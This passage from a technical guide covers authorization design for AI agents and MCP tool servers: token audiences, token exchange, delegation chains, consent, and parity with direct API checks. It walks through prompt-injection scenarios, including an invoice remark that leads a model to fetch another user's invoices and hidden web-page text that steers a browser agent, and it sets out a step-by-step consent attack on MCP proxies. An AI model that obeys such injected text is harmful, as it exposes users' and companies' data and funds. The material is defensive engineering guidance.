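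Suppose Maya's host also connects to a travel agency's tool server that uses the same sign-in service. If the sign-in service issued tokens without an audience, the agency could take the token it received for a hotel booking and present it to the invoice tool server, which would accept it as a genuine token for Maya. If the token names the agency as its audience, the invoice tool server can check this and refuse it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls this kind of confusion the most common exploit in production but includes no figures to support the claim.

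A token can have several audiences, but Campbell and colleagues advise against it. Each recipient could use the token at all the others, and every scope would apply at every service. If Maya's token named both the invoice API and the payroll API, and both recognized `payments:create`, a token meant for paying a supplier could also be used to pay a salary.

Audience binding works only if the sign-in service supports it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*. A sign-in service may ignore the `resource` parameter and issue a token without an audience, so the tool server has to make its own check. Some products let an administrator turn that check off. For example, Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* documents an `allow_any_audience` setting, which is off by default. A reviewer should look for such settings and also send the tool server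 a valid token meant for another service. The server should reject it with a 401.

### Why MCP forbids a tool server to pass on the token it received

Token exchange adds a step to each new piece of work, but the tool server shouldn't just forward Maya's token instead, mainly because of audience binding. The API should reject a token that names only the tool server, and the tool server should reject one that names only the API. If the token names both, either service can use it at the other.

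Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of July 28, 2026, turns this into explicit requirements. Together with the security considerations of the same revision, it sets these rules for tool servers that hosts reach over HTTP, the protocol of the web:

- The host must include the `resource` parameter in both its authorization request and its token request, even if the authorization server doesn't support it.
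- The host must send the token in a header with every request, and never as part of an address.
- The host must send the tool server only tokens from the tool server's own authorization server.
- The tool server must verify that each token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.
- If the tool server calls an API, it must use a separate token from that API's authorization server.
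- The host must compare the issuer named in a sign-in response with the one it expected, whenever the response names one.

The main change in July is the rule about checking the issuer. Dissanayaka writes that the previous revision only encouraged this check. The check protects a host that uses several authorization servers, in case a malicious one tries to make the host send it a code or token from an honest one. The list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also clarifies that a host's own credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them.

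These rules don't cover every tool server. Authorization is still optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as it was in the November 2025 revision. A tool server that runs as a process on the user's computer should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that token pass-through also makes incidents harder to investigate. A tool server may be unable to read a token meant for another service, and therefore unable to tell which host is calling. The API logs the identity in the token but has no record of the tool server that forwarded it. If a thief sends a stolen token through the tool server to copy invoices, neither log may show where the requests came from. According to the guidance, separate tokens also make it easier to add security checks to a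 tool server that only forwards requests today but may need its own checks later.

### The case for pass-through

Some developers think the ban on pass-through makes systems less secure. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) found that the official tool servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each took one static credential at startup. Every call through such a server has the same identity, so a company must either run a separate copy for each user or give all users the same access. peteski22 considers this design a rational response to rules that forbid pass-through without offering a standard way to carry the user's identity beyond the server.

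The alternative under discussion at the time was for the tool server to send the user to a login page. As peteski22 points out, this fails for scheduled jobs and in company networks that block outside login pages. In the post, peteski22 proposes that each MCP request carry a second token meant for the API, which the tool server would validate and forward. In support, peteski22 argues that API gateways have long worked this way and asks why anyone would trust a tool server with a user's data but not with a token.

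The API does need to identify the user to apply the user's rights, but token exchange makes this possible without pass-through. The API receives a token that names Maya, one tool server can work for many users, and Maya doesn't have to open a browser again because she has already signed in. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes a similar solution, in which the authorization server issues a new token that names the resource, the host and the tool server.

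A tool server that handles Maya's data can read the calls it receives. If it also holds a token for the API, it can make calls that nobody requested. Token exchange doesn't remove this risk, because the tool server still ends up with an API token, which it could misuse if compromised. But token exchange does involve the sign-in service, which can refuse the exchange, name the assistant in the new token, limit that token to a few minutes, and record which program asked for it. With pass-through, the sign-in service gives a token to the host and has no record that a tool server is using it.

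The comparison with gateways also has a weakness. In peteski22's sample code, the gateway accepts tokens whose audience is the API behind it. That is reasonable if the API's owner runs the gateway as the entrance to the API, because the token then reaches the service it was meant for. But a tool server is often a separate program from a different supplier, and the API's owner may not know it exists.

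The complaint about missing standards is still partly justified. South wrote in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardized how a tool server authenticates to the service behind it, and that developers often relied on custom solutions. The July 2026 revision requires a separate token, but the standards it builds on don't include token exchange, so developers still have to choose a method. If the API belongs to another company, that company's authorization server must also accept tokens from the user's sign-in service.

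### AWS's exchange with Salesforce

AWS has published a design that crosses this kind of company boundary. It is a reference implementation from a vendor that sells the services involved, and AWS reports no tests or customer results for it. In the example, employees in sales and finance use the same assistant to look up customer information, and some of that information is in Salesforce, a customer database run by another company. The assistant runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. A question about sales opportunities takes this route:

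1. The employee signs in through Amazon Cognito, AWS's sign-in service, which issues a signed token that includes the employee's department.
2. The chat application sends the question and the token to AgentCore. AgentCore verifies the signature, expiry, issuer and department before any of the agent's code runs.
3. AgentCore exchanges the token for an internal one that ties together the employee and the agent. Services outside AgentCore don't accept it.
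4. The agent's code uses the internal token to request access to Salesforce. AgentCore's identity service fetches the secret that the company shares with Salesforce and performs the token exchange, with the employee as the subject.
5. Salesforce validates the employee's identity against Cognito, which the company has registered there as a trusted sign-in service, and finds the matching Salesforce account.
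6. Salesforce issues a token for that account. The agent's code calls the Salesforce API with it, and Salesforce returns only the records that the employee may see.

The agent's query has no department filter for injected text to remove. The agent also can't request a token for someone else, because the internal token already determines the employee. The secret stays in AgentCore's identity service, but the agent's code receives the short-lived token for Salesforce. A builder who copies the design must keep this token out of the model's context.

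AWS calls this an on-behalf-of exchange, but its configuration sets the actor token to "None", so in the terms of *RFC 8693* it is impersonation, not delegation. Salesforce can apply the employee's rights, but the token doesn't name the agent as the actor. If a record changes unexpectedly, the company would have to compare Salesforce's log with its own to find out whether the employee or the agent changed it.

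Passing on the user's identity doesn't help if the service can't use it. In the same design, the assistant searches internal documents through an AWS service whose access rules can't take a document's department into account. The agent's code therefore adds a department filter to each search, a kind of application-level check that the design otherwise avoids. AWS acknowledges this and suggests separate document collections for companies that need stricter isolation.

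### Take the user's identity from the token, never from an argument

A tool server must take the caller's identity from the token it has verified and never from an argument that the model wrote. The rule sounds obvious, but it is easy to break by accident. Suppose the developer of Maya's assistant keeps the shared service account and wants the tool server to filter invoices by region. The tool server needs to know who is asking, so the developer adds a `user` argument to `list_invoices` and writes "The current user is maya" in the system prompt. This works in every ordinary test. Then a supplier sends an invoice with an instruction in the remarks field:

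1. The remarks tell the reader to complete the check by listing the invoices of user olivia, who works in the South region.
2. The model writes `{"tool": "list_invoices", "arguments": {"user": "olivia"}}`.
3. The tool server looks up Olivia's region and requests the South-region invoices under the service account.
4. The API returns them, because the service account may read every region.

Maya's assistant now has invoices that she isn't allowed to see, and the tool server's log lists Olivia as the requester. The same thing could happen without an attacker. If Maya asks whether Olivia has already dealt with a supplier, the model might put Olivia's name in the `user` argument because it seems relevant.

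The correction takes only a few lines:

```python
# Wrong: the model wrote this value
user = arguments["user"]

# Right: the sign-in service signed this value
claims = verify(token, issuer=SIGN_IN, audience=TOOL_SERVER)
user = claims["sub"]
```

The developer should also remove `user` from the tool's schema. A header such as `X-User` is no safer than an argument if the host fills it with text from the model. An argument can still name the person the request is about. In a personnel system, for example, `get_employee` takes an argument that specifies whose record to fetch. But the API identifies the caller from the token, then checks whether that caller may see the record.

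Delegation doesn't fix this mistake. Suppose the tool server stores a token for each user and selects one by the `user` argument. It would exchange Olivia's token and send the API a valid credential identifying the assistant as acting for Olivia, which would pass every token check.

If the tool server keeps an unfinished batch of payments between calls, the protocol's security guidance recommends storing it under both the user's identity from the verified token and the batch's identifier. The tool server would store Maya's batch 77 under `maya:77`, so a call made for Olivia with the same number would not find it.

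### APIs that accept only static keys

Many APIs can't process tokens from a company's sign-in service and accept only a static key, a long-lived secret reused across requests. A builder's options depend on whether the key belongs to a person or to the whole company.

A GitHub personal access token is a key that belongs to one person. If Maya runs a local tool server on her own computer with her own key, the API can apply her rights. The server effectively impersonates her with a credential that may last for months, so she should give the key as few permissions as the service allows. This becomes dangerous if a colleague moves the server to a shared machine, because everyone who uses it then acts as Maya. A shared tool server can instead store one key per user in a credential broker and select the key by the `sub` entry of the verified token.

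A company-wide key, such as a Stripe secret key, doesn't identify any user, so the tool server or a gateway has to verify Maya's token, apply her limits and record her name with each call, as with any API that can't tell users apart. If the service offers keys with restricted permissions, the company can use a read-only key for lookups and a separate key for payments, so that a bug in the lookup tool can't move money.

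Some of these APIs have a free-text field for a reference or comment, and the tool server can write Maya's identifier there. This makes the API's log more useful to an investigator, but the API can't verify the value and shouldn't base any decision on it.

### Agents that use a browser

Some agents operate a web browser instead of calling an API directly, reading pages and clicking buttons as a person would. If Maya's assistant uses a browser where she has already signed in to the accounting system, the browser sends the system her session cookie, the data that shows she has signed in, so the system can't distinguish the assistant's clicks from hers.

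The accounting system still checks Maya's rights when the assistant presses a button, so it would refuse a change to a supplier's bank details. South's warning that agents of this kind bypass all traditional API-based authorization controls is therefore somewhat too strong for a well-built web application. But the session has no scopes, no separate actor and no list of four permitted tools, so the assistant can do anything that Maya can do on that site.

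The browser may also hold sessions for other sites. If Maya has signed in to her email and the payroll system, an instruction hidden on a supplier's web page could send the assistant to either one, and the site would accept the assistant's requests as hers. The assistant would be impersonating Maya without the limits that a sign-in service can put on a token, so a builder should use an API wherever one exists.

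Where there is no API, the company can give the agent a separate browser profile that is signed in only to the sites it needs, and the host can block all other addresses. A separate account for the agent is better, because the accounting system can then limit and log the agent's actions separately from the user's. Each user's agent needs its own account, with no more rights than that user has, because a single account for the whole department would again be a shared service account.

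If the assistant has to use Maya's own session, only the host can distinguish the assistant's clicks from hers. The host should therefore log each of the assistant's clicks and pause before the assistant submits a payment so that Maya can decide. Websites could do more of the logging and confirmation themselves if agents could prove to them that they are agents. South calls for robust authentication of web agents, partly because websites that can't recognize agents may close themselves off.

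## Keep the identity through sub-agents, scheduled jobs and outside services

Token exchange gives the invoice API a token that names both Maya and her assistant. It works well when one agent does all the work, Maya has just signed in, and her own company runs the API. Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and outside services each break one of these conditions.

### Sub-agents

Suppose the assistant uses a sub-agent called `invoice-checker` to check invoice N-1042. That agent uses another, `scan-reader`, to compare the scanned original with the record in the accounting system. `scan-reader` now has to call the invoice API, and it is three hops away from Maya.

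Surapani and colleagues describe how the user's identity gets lost when a main agent hands work to a sub-agent. The main agent summarizes the request and passes on only part of it. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on. The API can authenticate this call but can't connect it to anything the user authorized.

To keep the connection, each agent's host exchanges the token it received for a new one that names its own agent as the current actor. If every agent shares a registered name with its tool server, as Maya's assistant does, the API receives a token like this from `scan-reader`:

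```json
{
  "iss": "urn:example:sign-in",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scan-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-checker",
      "act": {"sub": "invoice-assistant"}
    }
  },
  "aud": "urn:example:invoice-api",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "authorization_details": [
    {"type": "invoice", "actions": ["read"], "identifier": "N-1042"}
  ],
  "exp": 1791363720
}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and each `act` inside it names the agent one step closer to Maya. `authorization_details`, from the OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests, can describe a permission more precisely than a scope can. Here it limits the token to one invoice.

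Authority should shrink along the way:

| Hop | Token issued to | Permissions | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoice-assistant` | Read invoices, create payments | 9:05 |
| 2 | `invoice-checker` | Read invoices | 9:04 |
| 3 | `scan-reader` | Read invoice N-1042 | 9:02 |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) writes this rule as Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ, meaning the permissions at each hop must be a subset of those at the hop before. If a sentence hidden in the scan causes `scan-reader` to propose a payment, the API refuses it, because neither `scan-reader`'s token nor `invoice-checker`'s covers payments. Maya's own permissions also limit every hop.

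The nested `act` entries don't enforce the rule, because, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, recording a chain of delegation is different from reducing authority along it. In a token exchange, the agent asks for scopes and the sign-in service decides which to grant. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* warns that a client could receive scopes that an agent earlier in the chain never had. The sign-in service can prevent this by comparing the requested scopes with those in the token it receives. A builder can test this by requesting `payments:create` with `invoice-checker`'s token, which the sign-in service should refuse. The API can't correct the mistake later by inspecting the chain, because the token-exchange standard lets it use earlier actors only for its records.

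The company can also limit the length of the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) attaches a number K to a delegation. With K = 0 the receiving agent may not delegate further, and with K = 1 it may do so once. If the assistant delegates to `invoice-checker` with K = 1, `scan-reader` is the last agent in the chain.

Narrower permissions don't rule out data leaks. *Bounded Agents* notes that a token that lets an agent read documents and send email doesn't prevent it from combining the two.

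### Three ways to carry the chain

Repeated token exchange is one of three designs for carrying identity and authority over several hops.

| Design | How authority narrows | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token exchange | The sign-in service issues a narrower token at each hop | A sign-in service that every hop can reach | The standard doesn't force the service to narrow anything |
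| Transaction token | An internal service fixes the limits once, at the start | Services within one company that all accept the token | It doesn't narrow as the work moves on |
| Credential that the holder can narrow | Each holder adds restrictions that later holders can't remove | APIs that can verify the whole chain | Few APIs can do this, and revocation needs a separate check |

Transaction tokens are a design from the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). When a request enters the company's systems, an internal service replaces the request's access token with a short-lived signed token that records the user, the program that made the request and details such as the invoice number. Every service that handles the request passes on the same token, so a compromised service in the middle can't replace N-1042 with another invoice. This design suits the fixed sequence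 of services behind an API better than a chain of agents, because `scan-reader` would hold the same authority as the assistant.

According to *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), any holder of a macaroon or Biscuit token can add a restriction to it, but no holder can widen its permissions. `invoice-checker` could therefore add "only N-1042" without contacting the sign-in service. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, describes macaroons as adequate for simple cases within one organization where every verifier is trustworthy. Verifiers must be trustworthy because a service needs the secret key to verify a macaroon, and it could use the same key to create new ones.

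Several research proposals apply the same idea to agents. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the narrower token it gives to the next. The verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking each one's signature, whether its permissions were narrowed and whether it has been revoked. It never reuses an earlier result. A token with wider permissions than the one before it is malformed, so no policy setting can allow it. *SentinelAgent* (2026) links each token to its parent by a hash and requires every chain to start with a human user.

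These designs depend less on a sign-in service, but an API that verifies a credential entirely on its own can't detect that the company revoked it a minute ago. Repeated exchange is the better choice for Maya's company because all its agents already use one sign-in service. Surapani and colleagues describe preserving the chain and narrowing it at each hop as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

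### When the user is absent

Suppose Maya asks the assistant to check every night at 2:00 for invoices due the next day. She isn't signed in at that hour, and the five-minute token from the afternoon has expired. The company has three choices.

| Choice | Whose rights apply | Suitable work | If Maya leaves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored grant | Maya's | Her own recurring tasks, mainly reading | The company revokes the grant, and the job stops |
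| The agent's own identity | Those the company gave the agent | Jobs that belong to the department | The job continues, so someone else must be responsible for it |
| Fresh request to Maya | Maya's, once she responds | Payments and other sensitive steps | The request goes unanswered |

A stored grant is usually a refresh token, a long-lived credential that the host exchanges at the sign-in service for new access tokens. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July revision of MCP documents how hosts can request one. The revision also covers step-up authorization, in which a host requests more permissions during a task. Under the revision, the host should keep the scopes it requested earlier. Keeping them is convenient for work that lasts several days, but the token can accumulate permissions that later steps don't need. A refresh token is also more useful to a thief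 than an access token, so the host should store it in a credential broker.

Model Context Protocol's documentation describes background services that have to authenticate without a person who can consent. But if the agent signs in as itself, the API can't apply Maya's limits. An agent with its own identity is therefore suitable for a nightly list of overdue invoices that the whole department may see. If that agent ran everyone's personal jobs, it would become another shared service account.

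For Maya's nightly job, the best solution combines two of the choices. The host uses a stored grant that only allows it to read invoices, prepares the payments, and waits for Maya to sign in and approve them in the morning.

Maya's rights may change overnight. If the company lowers her limit from 5,000 to 2,000 euros, an API that looks up her current permissions on every call will apply the new limit at once, but one that relies on a role or limit written into the token will apply the old limit until the token expires. The host should also check before each run that Maya still works in accounts payable, because a job can do harm without calling the invoice API, for example by emailing a report to her old team.

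When Maya leaves, the company has to disable her account, revoke her refresh tokens and stop her scheduled jobs. It shouldn't transfer the jobs automatically to her successor, who hasn't agreed to them and may have different rights. A colleague who wants the nightly check can set it up again under their own identity.

### An agent in a shared channel

The department could also add the assistant to a group chat, where Maya, her colleague Olivia from the South region and their manager all give it instructions. The host should run each call under the identity of the person whose message started the task. It must not combine the members' rights, or Maya could read South-region invoices whenever Olivia is in the chat. It also shouldn't use the rights of whoever added the assistant, because everyone else in the chat would inherit them.

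Requests from different people can overlap in one conversation. Maya asks the assistant to check N-1042, and Olivia replies, "Looks fine, pay it." Olivia is asking for the payment, so the host should treat her message as a new request from her. The API then refuses the payment because Olivia has no rights in the North region. The host must get each author's identity from the chat service rather than from the message text, since anyone can type another person's name.

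Answers are harder to control than actions because everyone in the channel can read them. Olivia is allowed to ask for a South-region invoice, but Maya would see it too. The host can reply to Olivia privately or limit calls from the channel to data that every member may read. Earlier answers also stay in the shared context that the model reads, so the host needs to keep private results out of it. Otherwise, the assistant could repeat Olivia's figures to Maya the next day without calling the API.

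Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the related question of how an organization can tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. They leave it open in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, their concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### The consent attack on MCP proxies

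A user's consent can also end up authorizing the wrong program. Suppose Maya's company keeps its supplier contracts in an archive that another company runs. A third firm offers a tool server that connects agents to this archive. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls such a server a proxy, and describes an attack that is possible when four conditions hold:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID, the name under which a program registers, for all its dealings with the archive's authorization server.
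- The proxy lets new hosts register themselves and gives each its own client ID.
- The archive's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user for consent to each host before it forwards a request.

The attack then takes these steps:

1. Maya connects her assistant to the archive through the proxy and agrees on the archive's consent screen. The cookie in her browser now records her consent for the proxy's client ID.
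2. An attacker registers a host with the proxy and supplies an address under the attacker's control for the result of the sign-in.
3. The attacker sends Maya a link that starts a sign-in for this host, and she clicks it.
4. The proxy forwards the request under its fixed client ID. The archive's authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code, which a host can exchange for an access token, to the attacker's address.
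6. The attacker exchanges the code and can use the archive as Maya.

This is another confused deputy problem. Maya gave consent to her assistant, but the archive recorded it as consent for the proxy, which then used it for a stranger. The archive can't tell the two requests apart because they carry the same client ID.

The proxy therefore has to ask for consent itself. It must keep a list of the hosts each user has approved and check it before sending that user to the archive. If the user has not approved the host, the proxy must show a page with the host's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result. That address must match the registered one exactly, since a looser comparison could let an attacker substitute a similar address.

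The proxy links the user's approval to the later response with a random value called `state`, which it stores in a cookie or session. It must not store this value until the user has approved, because an attacker could otherwise skip the approval page with a crafted request. The proxy must also prevent other websites from displaying the page inside a frame, where they could trick Maya into clicking "approve".

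The July 2026 revision deprecates the kind of self-registration the attack relies on, but according to Model Context Protocol, proxies that still support it remain vulnerable. A reviewer can register a second test host, start a sign-in with a browser that has already approved the first, and check that the proxy requests approval again.

### Consent from the employer

An employee may not be the right person to decide whether an agent can connect to a company archive. In June 2026, MCP's maintainers declared stable an extension that gives this decision to the employer. Carleton (2026) presents it in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* as an answer to repeated consent prompts, one of the community's main complaints. Normally, every employee has to authorize every tool server, and the security team has no central record of what they allowed. An employee can also connect a personal account to a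 work tool by mistake.

The extension relies on a signed grant called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). If the archive had its own tool server and supported the extension, Maya's host would connect like this:

1. Maya signs in to the host through her company's identity provider, which is the sign-in service in the earlier examples. The host receives a signed statement of her identity.
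2. The host sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG for the archive.
3. The identity provider checks the administrators' rules, for instance on Maya's role or group. If they allow the connection, it issues the grant.
4. The host presents the grant to the archive's authorization server together with the host's own credentials.
5. The archive's authorization server checks the grant and applies its own rules. It may refuse the request, or issue an access token with the same or fewer permissions.
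6. The host calls the archive's tool server with this token.

Maya never sees a consent screen, and no consent cookie exists for an attacker to reuse. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the IETF draft behind the extension, requires the archive to check that the grant names the archive's authorization server as its only audience and that the host presenting the grant is the one named in it. The archive must already trust the company's identity provider for sign-in, because otherwise it could not match the grant to Maya's account.

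The extension doesn't protect every connection behind a tool server. If the archive's tool server calls another company's API, the host's grant won't work there, because Parecki and colleagues forbid reusing it with a different authorization server. The tool server would need a new grant or some other method, and a proxy there with a fixed client ID could still be open to the consent attack.

An access token that the archive has already issued can remain valid after an employee's access is revoked. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the extension's documentation, states that revocation takes effect immediately across all hosts, but this is true only of new grants. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts 300 seconds and the access token lasts 24 hours (86,400 seconds). If Maya loses her access just after the identity provider issues a grant, the host could redeem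 it just before it expires and use the archive for another day. These figures only illustrate the format, and the archive can choose a shorter token lifetime.

Anthropic's guide for developers connecting tool servers to its Claude models gives one hour as an example of a grant's lifetime. A short lifetime doesn't force users to sign in again, because Anthropic's software uses a refresh token from the identity provider to obtain new grants in the background. The agent therefore keeps its access while Maya is away, for as long as the refresh token is valid. Parecki and colleagues recommend that the identity provider use Maya's current attributes and the current rules each time it issues a grant this way.

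SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* adds that the identity provider can monitor when a token is issued but not what the agent does with it. A developer can also bypass the extension by adding a local tool server with a personal key. SlashID sells software to detect such cases, but both points follow from the design. Another drawback is that the host can connect to every approved server at first login, whether or not Maya's task requires it. An administrator approves which services her agent may use, but that approval doesn't establish whether she wants a particular call.

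Adoption has begun but is far from widespread. The Model Context Protocol announcement lists Okta as the first identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code among the hosts, and seven tool servers, including Atlassian's and Figma's. Anthropic still describes its support as a beta with a waiting list. The extension is useful only if the identity provider, the host and the tool server's authorization server all support it.

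### Do agents need new standards?

Tabata, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that agents mostly don't need new identity infrastructure. Enterprise systems have run background jobs and requested extra permissions for years, and the July revision of MCP applies these established OAuth practices to agents. On this view, a company with a well-run sign-in service needs to extend it rather than replace it.

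Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that OAuth assumes a person consents at the time and one program connects directly to one service. When agent A delegates to agent B and B to agent C, they find no production-ready standard that lets every service along the way trace the authority back to a person. *AIP* adds that separate organizations can't verify each other's tokens unless they arranged this beforehand, and that the holder of an OAuth token can't narrow its scope without the authorization server.

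Token exchange can record the original chain in nested `act` entries, so *AIP* overstates the case for new mechanisms when it claims that no such record exists. The claim is true of impersonation. *HDP* (2026), which proposes a separate record of delegation, acknowledges the nesting and presents its design as a complement to token exchange. It keeps the whole history in one token that a service can verify offline.

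The IETF is extending OAuth to carry identity from one organization's systems to another's, and in spring 2026 it asked for final comments on a draft (IETF, 2026). A later version of that draft, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026), handles longer chains by repeating the same procedure at every boundary. The ID-JAG is a more detailed version of this procedure for companies that share an identity provider. It carries the user's identity across the boundary, but Parecki and colleagues leave the treatment of actors to later work. They warn that a host could otherwise combine a valid user token with an unrelated agent's token and make the agent appear to have more authority than it does.

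Existing standards are therefore enough for Maya's nightly job, and for sub-agents within her company if the sign-in service narrows each token. They aren't yet enough for a chain of agents from several companies, where each service would have to verify every earlier agent and the limits on it. *Delegation Without Trust* similarly describes the individual parts as mature, but considers it an open question whether they can be combined to govern untrusted agents.

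In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues also build on existing standards. They propose a demonstration project that could use MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems. They also ask how to handle delegation, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link an agent's identity to the person who approves its work. The project would cover agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest case for the existing standards.

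The comment period ended on April 2, 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for November 10, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. Until NIST or the IETF settles how to verify a chain across companies, Maya's company can keep its sub-agents under its own sign-in service and let only the main assistant call outside APIs.

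## Apply the same checks as the direct API

When a token identifies Maya, the invoice API can apply her limits. But a tool server can bypass the API by answering from a cache, querying the database directly or searching an index of old invoices. Maya's limits then apply only if a developer has also built them into whichever of these routes the tool uses. To review such a tool, a builder needs an exact statement of what its checks should achieve.

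### What parity means

Parity is the condition that a tool call never succeeds where the API would refuse the same user's direct request. For every user *u*, operation *o*, object *x* and set of arguments *a*:

tool(*u*, *o*, *x*, *a*) ⇒ api(*u*, *o*, *x*, *a*)

The left side is true if the tool server carries out the call, and the right side is true if the API would accept the direct request at that moment. Carrying out a call includes returning its result, so a tool also breaks parity if it returns a field that the API would leave out. If one tool call stands for several API requests, the right side is true only if the API would accept all of them.

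| Maya's request | Direct API request | Tool call | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read North-region invoice N-1042 | Accepted | Accepted | Holds |
| Pay a North-region invoice of 3,000 euros when the assistant's own limit is 1,000 | Accepted | Refused | Holds |
| Read South-region invoice N-2071 | Refused | Refused | Holds |
| Read N-2071 through a tool that uses a shared service account | Refused | Accepted | Broken |

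Parity allows the tool to be stricter than the direct API but not more permissive. If the tool refuses something that Maya may do, she can still do it on the web page, but if it allows something that she may not do, she gains access that nobody granted her. The company may also want the assistant to do less than Maya can, because the model might follow a remark on an invoice that she might recognize as suspicious. The company can remove a tool, lower a limit or require confirmation without breaking parity.

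Parity doesn't show whether Maya asked for an action, so the bogus 4,900-euro payment satisfies it. A tool with parity also inherits any flaw in the API. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, describes one in Plane, a project-management product. Anyone with an account in one workspace could copy or delete another workspace's files if they knew that workspace's short name and the file's ID, both of which could appear in public links. CERT/CC couldn't reach Plane, and no patch was available when it published its note. A tool that called Plane's API with each user's own token would have the same flaw because it would rely on the same checks.

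### Three ways to achieve parity

Suppose Maya types, "Compare invoice N-1042 with N-2071." N-2071 belongs to the South region, but its number doesn't show this. The model writes a `get_invoice` call for each invoice. A builder can apply Maya's limits to the second call in three ways.

The simplest way to apply the same checks is to have the tool server call the public API that the web page uses. The tool server exchanges Maya's token and requests `GET /invoices/N-2071`. The API loads the invoice, compares its region with Maya's and returns status code 403. The tool server contains no rule about regions and only passes on the refusal. It must not retry with a service account, even to make the tool more reliable.

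Alternatively, the tool server and the API can share one policy function. This suits a tool server that is part of the accounting system and loads invoices itself:

```python
def may_read_invoice(user, invoice):
    return (invoice.company == user.company
            and invoice.region in user.regions)
```

Both programs load the invoice and Maya's current record, call this function, and refuse the request if the result is false.

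In the remaining method, a developer studies the API's rules and repeats its checks in the tool server. This may be the only choice if the API accepts just a company-wide key and can't identify Maya.

Any of these methods can refuse N-2071 on the day the tool goes live. They differ in what happens when the API changes. Suppose the company decides that only managers may read invoices from law firms:

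| Method | Work needed for the new rule | How parity gets lost over time |
|---|---|---|
| Call the public API | One change in the API | The tool server keeps calling an old version of the API, or an internal one that expects its callers to have made the checks |
| Share a policy function | One change in the function and a new release of both programs | One program still runs the old release, or a developer puts the rule in the API's own code instead of the function |
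| Repeat the checks | Separate changes in the API and the tool server | Nobody tells the tool server's developers about the new rule |

A tool server that calls the public API often starts bypassing it when the API lacks an operation. For example, the department wants the assistant to find duplicate invoices, which the API can't do, so a developer writes a database query for this one tool. The query works but doesn't apply any of the API's rules.

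A shared function can give the API and the tool server different answers if they use different data. If the API reads Maya's regions from the personnel system and the tool server reads them from a nightly copy, their answers can differ for most of a day after she changes jobs. The company can run the function as a service that both programs call, which prevents mismatched releases and can also supply the data. Each check then needs a network request, and both programs stop working if the service fails.

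If the tool server's copy of a rule drifts from the API's and becomes too permissive, the error is easy to miss. An employee will complain if a rule is too strict for her to do her work, but she has no reason to report one that allows too much, because everything appears to work. Maya's company should therefore call the public API wherever it can, even if this makes the assistant a little slower. If it has to copy a rule, whoever changes the rule in the API should also be responsible for changing the copy.

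### What has to match

The check on a function has to depend on what the call does, because one tool may cover several operations. Maya's assistant has separate tools for reading and paying invoices, but some developers prefer a single `manage_invoice` tool with an `action` argument of "read", "pay" or "delete". If the tool server only checks that Maya may use `manage_invoice`, a call with the "delete" action will go through even if she isn't allowed to delete invoices. The tool server has to map each action to the corresponding API operation and check that Maya may perform it.

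Object checks have to cover every identifier in the arguments. If `get_invoice` accepted a list and the tool server checked only the first entry, a user allowed to read N-1042 but not N-2071 could get both by listing N-1042 first. `pay_invoice` might also take the number of the company account to pay from, which needs its own check because permission to pay the invoice doesn't imply permission to use that account.

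A tool needs to apply the API's field restrictions to both reads and writes. Suppose the invoice record contains a fraud score that the API leaves out of its responses to Maya. A tool that fetches the full record and tells the model to keep the score confidential has already broken parity with the API, because the score is now in the model's context. A tool can also reveal a field without returning it. If `list_invoices` lets the model filter by fraud score, the model can work out any invoice's score from a few calls with different thresholds. A tool that writes a whole record to the API's database could let the model fill in a field such as `approved_by`, which the API would never accept from Maya.

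Tenant separation keeps each customer's data in a hosted service separate from other customers' data. If Maya's company rents its accounting system, another customer may have its own invoice N-1042, and a tool server that looks up invoices by number alone could return the wrong company's invoice. The company's identity has to come from the verified token, as the user's does.

Asana, a maker of project management software, had a failure of this kind in its own MCP server. According to UpGuard (2025), a security vendor, Asana released the server on May 1, 2025, and on June 4 discovered a bug that could have exposed information from one customer's Asana domain to other customers who used the server. There was no indication that an attacker had exploited the bug or that anyone had viewed the data. Asana took the server offline, and on June 16 it notified every customer with a user of the server.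 It also advised customers to delete any data that belonged to another organization. According to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status messages, Asana mentioned only maintenance until June 16, and the server was running again the next day.

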